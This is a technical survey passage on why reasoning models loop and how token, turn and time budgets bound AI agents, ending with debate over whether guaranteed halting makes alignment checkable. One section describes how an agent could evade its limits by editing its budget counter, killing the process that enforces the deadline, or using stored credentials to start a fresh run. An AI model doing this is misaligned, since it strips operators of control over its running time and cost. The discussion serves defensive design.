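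Some formal tools for checking language models assume that generation ends. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that uses the probabilities of complete responses. The proof that these probabilities add up to 1 assumes that generation either ends with probability 1 or has a maximum length. The first assumption holds for a transformer that samples from its full softmax distribution. It needs a separate proof under a narrower decoding rule, but a maximum length ends generation under any rule.

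Training can lower the end token's probability where text should end. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports this in models for conversations about autism therapy. The researchers gave each model a question and a reference answer, then recorded the end token's probability where the answer stopped and over the next 16 greedily picked tokens. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, gave the end token a lower probability after that point than models trained only to imitate good answers. A modified version of the method largely restored the probability. If these models are standard transformers, they were all tight before and after training, so a check for tightness would not have detected the change.

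## Keeping reasoning models from running on

Developers train reasoning models to generate a long chain of thought before answering. The models usually end the chain of thought with a special token and the answer with the ordinary end token, so a run can fail to stop in either part. Many good chains of thought run to thousands of tokens, so length alone is not a sign of failure. The clearest sign is a loop, in which the model repeats the same passage until it reaches a limit.

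### How often open models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They drew 20 answers per problem at each setting, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it contained some string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The table gives the results for greedy decoding. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of weights.

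| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, meaning their developers trained them on chains of thought that QwQ-32B generated. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as its teacher, so the gap between 30% and 4% suggests errors in what the smaller model learned.

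The measured rate of looping depends on how a loop is defined. If an answer counts as looping when it contains the same 10-token string at least 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rises from 4% to 49%. But Pipis and colleagues read the answers that counted only under this looser definition and found that nearly all of them repeated text for harmless reasons, such as reusing a formula.

Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then kept repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A limit that applies only to the chain of thought may not catch such loops.

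### Hard steps and easy steps

Pipis and colleagues propose two causes of looping. The first is that a model may fail to learn a hard step that makes progress, while it easily learns one that leads nowhere. On an AIME problem about grouping twelve letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its text just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made progress every time, while the smaller model looped again every time.

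They also prove a small proposition about this. Suppose n kinds of situation are equally common and each has its own right next step. The training data contain the right step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same in every situation, with probability p. A model that cannot tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them, so it fits the data best by giving the easy step probability p and each of the n right steps probability (1 − p)/n.

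With n = 5 situations and a probability p = 0.3 of the easy step in each, the hard step that makes progress has probability 0.7, so greedy decoding with the true probabilities would always move forward. Across all five situations, though, each hard step makes up only 0.7/5 = 14% of the training data, while the easy step makes up 30%. The model learns these overall frequencies, so greedy decoding picks the easy step, as it would for any n of 3 or more at this p. If that step leads back to an earlier point, such as a restatement of the problem, the model faces the same choice and picks the easy step again.

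To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers on walks through a graph. A start node leads to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. At every node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. On a graph with shorter paths, where the right choice is easier to learn, the looping disappeared.

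### Mistakes that come back

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a second experiment, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after reaching a wrong end, so the correct probability for each path was 20%. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this small preference into a loop, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

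At least part of the persistence comes from what the model learned, rather than from copying its own earlier choices. The path ranked second also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and the model could not have been copying it, because greedy decoding never picks that path.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

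Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. The researchers examined two AIME answers in which the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun. They reproduced this effect in the first graph experiment by making one in every thousand training walks an endless loop. As the previous section explained, a transformer that samples from its full distribution still ends with probability 1, but inside such a loop the end token can become so improbable that this guarantee has no practical value.

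These graph results come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the small models after a reader pointed out a fault in how the training handled padding, and their main conclusions stayed the same.

### What a higher temperature changes

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the most probable tokens. The program divides every token's score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Greedy decoding corresponds to T = 0. For the example with five hard steps, the probabilities change as follows:

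| Temperature | Easy step | The right hard step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

At T = 1 the model no longer gets stuck in a loop, but it takes the right step 14% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that had learned the step. If every other choice leads back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average instead of 1.4. The error that caused the loop is still there, and it now makes the output longer.

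Pipis and colleagues measured this in a version of the first graph task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths. At T = 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal within the limit in 72% of tests, while a perfect learner almost always did. In the second experiment, the model's errors were small, so changing the temperature almost completely fixed the problem. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and the walks were the right length.

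The real models looked more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, but their answers were still longer than their teacher's.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test built from tasks that tend to cause loops. It has 700 questions, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, and two kinds of logic puzzle. The researchers counted repeated digits and repeated sentences separately. They ran the open models in the table at a temperature of 0.6 and the two closed ones, Gemini and Claude, at their default settings.

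| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

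These rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 6.7% of the AIME 2025 problems at the same settings.

Some of the counted loops may not be failures either. One sample question asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The right answer is 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues count any run of repeated digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, so they may count a correct answer as one. In another question, each of twelve people makes a statement about who is lying. Qwen3-32B correctly found that two solutions fit, which was all it needed to answer. It then assumed that such a puzzle should have only one solution, and looped while searching for its mistake.

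Raising the temperature usually helped here too. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's total fell from 92% at a temperature of 0.1 to 19% at 1.0. But Phi-4-reasoning's rate of repeating digits rose with temperature, from 20% to 39%, so a higher temperature does not even reliably hide the problem.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and size. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In both Qwen families in the table, the largest model repeated sentences less often than the smallest. In the Qwen3 family, however, larger models repeated digits more often, which cancelled the gain. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so there is little need to write out hundreds of digits, and Pipis and colleagues would have seen mostly repeated reasoning.

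The settings also differ. Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty to tokens that had already appeared, while Pipis and colleagues applied none and based their claim about size on results at low temperatures. Duan and colleagues also compared models from different families, and across families training seems to matter more than size. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a later distilled model, looped on 15% of LoopBench, far less than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is four times as large.

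A third measurement supports the claim about size for mathematical reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers to AIME 2025 problems that kept returning to a line of reasoning the model had already rejected. With greedy decoding, the share was 83% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 52% for the 7B version. With nucleus sampling, it was 48% and 38%.

There is less evidence on newer models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that models with 26 and 31 billion weights still looped substantially on three prompts chosen because they cause loops. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens did not change the looping, so the extra tokens were wasted. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of six Arabic-centred models, all of which went through a training stage against loops, including the largest, with 375 billion weights. No comparable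 study seems to cover the leading closed models of 2026, and the 5% figures describe systems that their developers have since replaced.

### Remedies that guarantee an end

Like any other step budget, a hard token limit ends every run, but a model cut off in the middle of its chain of thought gives no answer.

The program running a reasoning model can force it to stop thinking. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the program appends the token that ends the chain of thought once the model reaches a limit. The model then has to answer from whatever it has worked out so far. This bounds only the thinking, so the answer needs its own limit. With 8,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the answer, the whole text has at most 9,001 tokens, including the forced one.

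The same program can also prolong the thinking by blocking the token that ends it and appending the word "Wait". This raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. But doing it too often pushed the model into loops, so a program that extends the thinking must also limit how many times it does so.

Asking a model to stop is much less reliable than forcing it to stop. When Duan and colleagues detected a loop, they inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Depending on the model, between 58% and 82% of the looping chains of thought then finished within 4,000 tokens. The researchers measured whether the thinking ended, but not whether the answer was right.

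A ban on repetition also guarantees halting, but the limit it sets is too large to be useful. Suppose the program never lets the same sequence of four tokens occur twice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000^4 = 10^20 such sequences, so the text must end after at most about 10^20 tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take more than twice the age of the universe. The ban stops exact loops, but a model could still count upwards or rephrase the same doubt for longer than anyone would wait.

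A ban on repeated passages also blocks repetition that a text needs, such as a name or a line of code. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tests a softer penalty called DRY, which lowers the probability of continuing a repeated passage without forbidding it. Over 16,566 texts from three small models, DRY reduced a measure of exact repetition by 47%, more than any other soft penalty tested, but it can't guarantee that a model will stop repeating itself.

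### Training a model to be brief

People can craft inputs that prolong a model's reasoning, so a low average length on ordinary questions does not prove an upper bound on length. This applies to every method that shortens answers through training.

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to write as many tokens as the prompt asks for. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses the requested length. On mathematics problems, the trained model missed the requested length by about 3% on average, and at equal lengths it was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than a model forced to stop by s1's method. It followed the requested length less closely on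 other subjects. L1 lacks the formula that makes Welleck's earlier self-terminating models stop.

Training for brevity can also backfire. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes a method that teaches models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of each medical question. The table shows the method's results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
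|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 410 |
| Adaptive length, with a penalty on repetition | 55.6% | 64 |
| Adaptive length, without the penalty | 13.3% | 1,024 |

With the penalty, the model needed less than a sixth of the tokens and lost about one point of accuracy. Training collapsed without it, and the model repeated phrases until the 1,024-token limit cut it off. Models from the Qwen2.5 family did not need the penalty, so developers cannot assume that a recipe that works on one model is safe on another.

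### Penalising needless steps

Length is a crude target, because some problems need long reasoning. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a more selective method. It scores each chain of thought by its length and by the share of its steps that only review earlier ones, then trains the model to prefer chains with low scores. A second stage penalises a correct answer only if it is much longer than the shortest correct answer to the same question.

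*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that penalises reasoning that leads away from a correct answer. Many chains of thought state a provisional answer and then continue. If a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, the method rewards the reasoning before that answer and penalises the reasoning after it, more heavily the longer it continues. Each repeated confirmation of a right answer receives a smaller reward.

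Lee and colleagues tested their method on a model with 4 billion weights and four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 55.7% before training, 57.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 58.1% after an improved version of it. Adding their method to the improved version raised the average to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. A simple bonus for short correct answers reached 56.9% on average, no better than ordinary training. But Lee and colleagues say their model reasons for longer, though more productively, so their method should not be expected to shorten runs.

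*Jais 3* targets loops directly in a training stage that uses loops the model itself has generated and trains it to prefer other tokens. Because the training data comes from loops already seen, the method cannot rule out new ones.

### Detecting a loop before it starts

Once a model repeats itself exactly, a program can find the loop by comparing strings. Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops of repeated sentences before they began. They noticed that models often restate the same idea in different words, with many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait", before repeating themselves exactly.

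Their detector averages the network's internal numbers over each sentence and turns them into a score x, which is higher when the text resembles a loop. It then keeps a running total,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score of normal text. Normal sentences keep the total near 0, while a series of suspicious ones makes it climb. If r is 0.5 and the scores are 0.4, 1.5, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.9, the total goes 0, 1.0, 0.8, 2.0, 3.4. The detector raises an alarm only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. With a threshold of 1.5 and a requirement of two sentences, it would do so after the fifth.

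Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before they began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal answers, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be if loops were rarer. If 5% of answers looped, then at the rates measured for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (74% of loops caught and 24% false alarms), the detector would catch 37 of the 50 loops in 1,000 answers and interrupt 228 of the 950 normal answers. About six in seven alarms would be false.

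An early alarm made it somewhat easier to end the thinking. Asking R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to conclude worked in 88% of cases after an early alarm, compared with 80% after the repetition had begun. Whether this benefit outweighs the false alarms depends on how much harm an interruption does. A detector can save tokens on runs that would otherwise loop up to the limit, but the limit is still needed for loops the detector misses and for texts that run on without repeating.

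## Setting limits for agents and for running time

A token limit ends each text that a model generates, but an agent can generate any number of texts. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most 20 turns, where a turn is one call to the model and the action that follows. A second agent checks the report, always reaches a verdict, and restarts the writer if it finds a fault. The pair can still run forever, because nothing limits how many times the checker restarts the writer.

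*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in published software, including one in a virtual assistant from NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty output, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the model's input and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model kept returning empty outputs, the program would keep running, even though each call would end.

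### What keeps an agent running

| Cause | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | An agent sends the same search again and again | A limit on turns for the whole task |
| Retries | A program calls the model again whenever its output is malformed | A limit on attempts |
| Agents that call one another | A checker returns every draft to the writer | One limit on the calls of all agents together |
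| Waiting | A search tool never replies | A timeout on each call and a deadline for the run |
| Jobs left behind | A script keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped | An expiry time for each job |

Retry limits multiply when several layers of software each have one. If the agent, the tool and the network library the tool uses each make up to three attempts, one request can be sent 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 times.

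A token budget does not end a wait, because waiting uses no tokens. Two agents that are each waiting for a message from the other could wait forever with most of their budget left. Only a time limit ends such a wait. Many timeouts measure the time since the last data arrived, so a service that sends one character every 29 seconds never triggers a 30-second timeout. A deadline for the whole call applies however often data arrives.

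Ending the agent's process may leave a background script or a rented server running. An engineer can run the agent and everything it starts inside one container, which the operating system can shut down as a whole. Shutting down the container won't stop a server rented from another company, so the rental needs an end date.

### Missing limits in published code

Hou and colleagues built a program that analyzes an agent's source code without running it. The program looks for paths that lead back to another call of a model, tool or agent, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. It reported 74 possible faults, and they read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

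| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflows that lead back to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Other delegation and checking loops | 5 |

Popular frameworks for building agents already offer limits. LangChain, for instance, has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's framework raises an error after a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave such limits out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong loop, as in the example of the writer and the checker. In one project, the instruction to leave the loop exits only an inner loop over the model's tool calls, so the outer loop continues as long as the model keeps generating web search calls.

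The 47 projects are 0.7% of the collection, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents run forever. The faults are paths in the code that could repeat without limit, and some may never do so in practice. The tool also doesn't detect agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code.

### Agents that miss their stopping conditions

A system can have a stopping condition that the model fails to recognise. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into types with the help of human experts. Agents repeated completed steps in 15.7% of the failures, did not recognise that the task should end in 12.4%, and stopped too early in 6.2%.

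These are shares of all the labelled failures, so 15.7% is not the proportion of runs that got stuck. The figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which covers models from 2024 and 2025, and earlier versions give different ones. They are still a good reason not to rely solely on the model's judgement to end the loop.

Stopping a run as soon as it repeats a step would be a poor substitute. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones, so this rule would have stopped most of the successful runs. Some repetition is useful, as when an agent checks every minute whether a long calculation has finished.

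### When agents start other agents

An agent limited to 50 turns and 8,000 tokens per turn can generate at most 50 · 8,000 = 400,000 tokens. If it may also start three agents with the same limits in each turn, it can start up to 150. If each of those can start 150 more, and this last group can't start any, there are up to 1 + 150 + 150² = 22,651 agents, which together can generate about 9 billion tokens.

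| Levels below the first agent | Agents at most | Tokens at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400,000 |
| 1 | 151 | 60.4 million |
| 2 | 22,651 | 9.06 billion |
| 3 | 3,397,651 | 1.36 trillion |

At $10 per million tokens, the first agent costs at most $4, and the two levels below it raise the maximum total to about $90,600. Without a limit on depth, the total has no bound, because each agent could start another just before it stops.

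The table also counts only the tokens that the agents generate. If each call reads all the text from the earlier turns, the first agent alone reads up to 8,000 · (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 9.8 million tokens. Providers usually charge for those too, so a budget has to specify which tokens it counts.

### One counter for all of them

A shared counter restores a useful bound. If it starts at 2 million and every agent has to draw its tokens from it, the whole group generates at most 2 million tokens, enough for 250 full-length turns, however many agents there are and however deeply they are nested. Each agent can keep its own limits, but the bound on the total no longer depends on them.

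The test environment in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) charges the calls that power the agent and any further model calls the agent makes to the same budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a more detailed arrangement, in which each process has its own budget and every charge also counts against the process that started it, and so on up to the first. An agent can then give a helper 300,000 of its 2 million tokens. If the helper wastes them by starting more agents, the rest of the group can still use the other 1.7 million.

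A shared counter can fail if two agents use it at the same moment. If 10,000 tokens are left, both agents can read 10,000, make a call that uses 8,000 each, and together use 16,000. Khan (2026) tested this case in *Token Budgets*. Agents with an unprotected counter exceeded the budget in all 30 trials, but they never exceeded it in 30 trials with a lock, which lets only one agent at a time read and change the counter. Khan also wrote a library in the programming language Rust that rejects a program before it runs if two agents could spend the same budget.

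The mistake occurs in real software. Khan collected 63 reports of agents that overspent, from 21 frameworks, and linked 11 cases in the catalogue to this kind of clash. Because Khan searched for reports of overspending, the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

The program also has to update the counter before each call. If it only records what a call has used, the last call can go over the limit, and 150 agents calling at once could exceed it by up to 1.2 million tokens. A safer program subtracts the most that a call could use, makes the call and then returns the unused part. This leaves some of the budget idle. Khan's default method set aside 6.2 times what calls actually used, on average, so it could refuse a call that the budget would have covered.

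Better estimates reduce this waste, but they must not be too low. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the common rule of four characters per token can be wrong by 20% to 40% for code and text in languages other than English. Khan notes that providers of reasoning models charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover, so the guarantee does not extend to these models unless the provider also limits the reasoning.

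A run usually needs several limits. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defence against inputs designed to exhaust an agent's resources. The defence limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds, and each tool call to 120 seconds. The tool limits alone would allow 400 · 120 = 48,000 seconds of waiting, more than 13 hours, but the overall deadline cuts this to 35 minutes.

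### Keeping the counter out of the model's reach

A step budget fails if the program it limits can reset the counter, and an agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to do so. It could change the file that holds the counter, end the process that watches the clock, or use a stored password to start a new run with a fresh budget. An agent trained to finish its tasks may do this without intending to escape a limit, because it may treat a short timeout as another error to fix.

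A limit written into the model's instructions is even weaker, because the model may miscount its turns, or the program running the model may drop the instruction when it shortens a long text. Stating the limit can still help the model plan, as long as something else enforces it. In *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a budget among several problems, the agent sees how many actions it has used and how many remain, while the program running it counts the actions and blocks any beyond the limit.

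The environment in *Agent in a Bottle* has both kinds of limit. Shell commands that the agent waits for stop after 120 seconds by default, but the agent may set a longer time, so this timeout is not a guarantee. The surrounding program enforces the budgets for time and model calls, and ends the run when either is used up. A reviewer can sort an agent's limits in the same way by asking which process enforces each one and whether the agent has permission to change that process.

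### Stopping with the work half done

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave damage, whereas stopping a calculation loses only the answer. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. If it deletes each record before copying it, a stop between the two steps loses a record. If it copies first, the same stop leaves a duplicate, which someone can remove later. Designers can't choose where the limit will fall, so they have to order the steps so that a stop at any point is tolerable.

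The agent also needs some resources to finish. When the budget in *R³-Bench* runs out, the program blocks further counted actions but still lets the agent do its bookkeeping and hand in its results. *Bounded Autonomy* sets aside 10% of the token budget for recovery and allows three attempts. The finishing phase needs its own limit because it might not end otherwise.

Actions on outside systems are harder to handle. If a timeout ends a call to a payment service, the payment may or may not have gone through, and trying again could charge the customer twice. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique number, so that the service ignores a repeated request. The program should also record each action before starting it and after completing it, so that whoever takes over can see which actions are in doubt. When the outcome of a call is unclear and *Agent libOS* has no better measurement, it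 counts the maximum against the budget to avoid underestimating usage. According to its description, a failure in the accounting cannot undo an effect that has already occurred outside the system.

A moving machine also needs a backup program for when its controller is stopped. A drone whose controller reaches its step limit still has to land, so a simpler program with its own time bound must take over.

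### From steps to seconds

Guaranteeing an answer by a deadline requires converting steps into seconds. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting hardware states. A tool that calculates an upper bound on this time needs a limit on how many times each loop can run, so the proof of halting has to come first.

Two runs with the same number of operations can take very different times. A processor keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast memory called a cache. If reading a number takes 4 cycles from the cache and 200 from main memory, a million reads take anywhere from 4 million to 200 million cycles. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, lists other features that make running time hard to bound, including pipelines, which overlap several instructions, and branch prediction, which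 guesses the next instruction.

A time bound can be unsafe even if it assumes the slowest case for every read. On many processors, data that arrives early can change the order in which later instructions run, and the new order can take longer overall. Engineers call this a timing anomaly. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor for neural networks that avoids the problem. Each core has its own local memory, which a schedule fixed in advance fills before the core needs the data. Only the main memory varies in speed, so engineers can assume its slowest behaviour and combine the worst cases of the parts into a bound for the whole.

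Measurements cannot guarantee a limit on running time, because the slowest run in a test may not be the slowest possible. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) cites tests that found large variations in running time, with many outliers, for image networks on several generations of iPhone chips.

The number format a network uses also affects whether its running time can be guaranteed. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a network that steers a model racing car and must produce a command every 100 milliseconds. The analysis guarantees an answer within 82.83 milliseconds when the network uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. It could not guarantee that the network would meet the deadline with floating-point numbers, whose calculations take a less predictable time.

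### Neural networks for aircraft

Aviation has some of the strictest timing requirements. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that turns a trained network with a fixed sequence of layers into C code, written so that a second tool, OTAWA, can bound its running time. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends the tool from one processor core to several.

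They tested it on a network based on GoogLeNet, a design for recognising images. OTAWA bounded each layer separately, and the bounds for one core add up to 2.90 × 10^10 cycles, or 29 seconds on a processor that runs a billion cycles a second. With the work divided among four cores, the bound fell by only 8%, to 2.68 × 10^10. Two large layers at the start, which the schedule does not divide, account for 83% of the total. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

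Using several cores also brings back a kind of loop that a forward pass on one core doesn't have. When one core needs a result from another, it checks a flag repeatedly until the other core sets it, and nothing in the loop limits the number of checks. The wait ends because the schedule is fixed beforehand and the other core does a bounded amount of work before it sets the flag. At each point where one core waits for another, the researchers therefore take the time of the slowest core and continue counting from there.

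This is the most complete example here of a time bound for a whole network, but it does not guarantee the running time on a particular aircraft computer. OTAWA could not analyse the chip on which the researchers ran the network, so they calculated the bounds for a different one. They add a margin for delays caused by cores competing for memory and leave a detailed study of those delays to others. On the real chip, one layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine of ten runs and far longer in the other. The researchers call the code certifiable, meaning that it is designed to meet the requirements, and they note that ED-324, the planned aviation standard for machine learning, is still unpublished.

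The method also suits only small and medium-sized networks on processors that do nothing else. A large language model usually runs in a data centre, where its speed depends partly on other users' requests. The model's operator can set a deadline that ends the run, but the model may not have produced an answer by then.

### Tight limits and long tasks

People are giving agents longer tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable. An agent may work much faster than a person, but to finish a 16-hour task within the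 35 minutes of *Bounded Autonomy*, it would have to be more than 27 times as fast.

A high limit wastes a lot of time when agents often fail. Suppose successful runs take 2 hours on average, half of all runs fail, and every failed run continues until a limit of 8 hours. The average run takes 5 hours, and failed runs use 80% of the total time. Lowering the limit to 3 hours would halve the average to 2.5 hours, but it would also cut off any run that would have succeeded later. Past runs can help to set the limit, unless an earlier limit cut off the long ones.

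An operator can also grant the time in stages. An agent might get 2 hours, after which it saves its work and a person decides whether it has made enough progress to continue for another 2. If the operator allows at most four extensions, the agent works for at most 10 hours, and a run that is making little progress can end after 2.

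## Judging what a halting guarantee proves about behaviour

An agent that is guaranteed to stop within ten hours can still delete the wrong database in the first minute. Some researchers have nevertheless argued that guaranteed halting makes it possible to prove that a system behaves well. Whether they are right depends mainly on how many different inputs the system can receive.

### Rice's theorem

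No general procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same is true of any property of what a program computes, such as "it never outputs a password", if some programs have that property and others lack it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose a tester could always determine whether a program has some property. Assume that a program that never returns anything lacks the property (otherwise, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let q be a program that has it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, we write a new program that takes any input y, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs q on y. If M halts on w, the new program computes exactly what q does, so it has the property. If M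 runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it lacks the property. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem applies to what programs compute, not to their text. A computer can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains no `while` loop.

### The containment argument and the reply

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They describe a program that runs any given Turing machine and then performs a harmful act. The program does harm exactly when the machine halts, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine and takes the state of the world as input, and they conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

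Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A strategy that blocks any program lacking a proof of harmlessness is computable, and it never lets a harmful program through if the proofs are sound. It fails the definition only because it blocks some harmless programs. The researchers write that any practical test will have an error rate above zero, but under their theorem all the errors could be false alarms.

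CSER replied that limits on checking arbitrary programs do not apply to programs that engineers have designed to be checked. For example, researchers have formally verified that an operating system meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and argued, without proof, that restricted programs would be of no use against problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER points out that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, yet people choose what to work on for reasons, and their behaviour is not unpredictable in principle.

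CSER is right about what the theorem proves, but the reply does not show that anyone can check a current AI system. CSER accepts that a system can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

### Melo and colleagues' proposal

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems that always halt so that someone can check them. The paper assumes that someone has already written a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. It defines a system as aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input.

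Melo and colleagues start from networks with a fixed number of layers, which always halt. A generation loop or an agent loop around the network removes this guarantee, and a run that never ends may give the judge nothing to assess. They therefore force the system into a final state that no later input can make it leave. They can do this with a counter outside the model or with a hidden parameter that fixes the output after a certain number of rounds. They allow several final states, perhaps about 32, so that specialists can examine each one. They argue that once such a system is certain to halt, its alignment becomes decidable.

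They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes delay costly. The utility of reaching state s at time t is

U(t, s) = R(s) − α · e^(βt),

where R(s) is the reward and α and β are constants. If rewards never exceed 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the utility is negative from step 47 onwards. Melo and colleagues write that this mathematically guarantees halting, but a utility function only ranks outcomes. A perfect maximiser would stop in time if stopping gave it a higher utility, but a trained system may not be one. Graves's penalty on extra updates had the same weakness, and he needed a cap as well. The counter does provide a guarantee.

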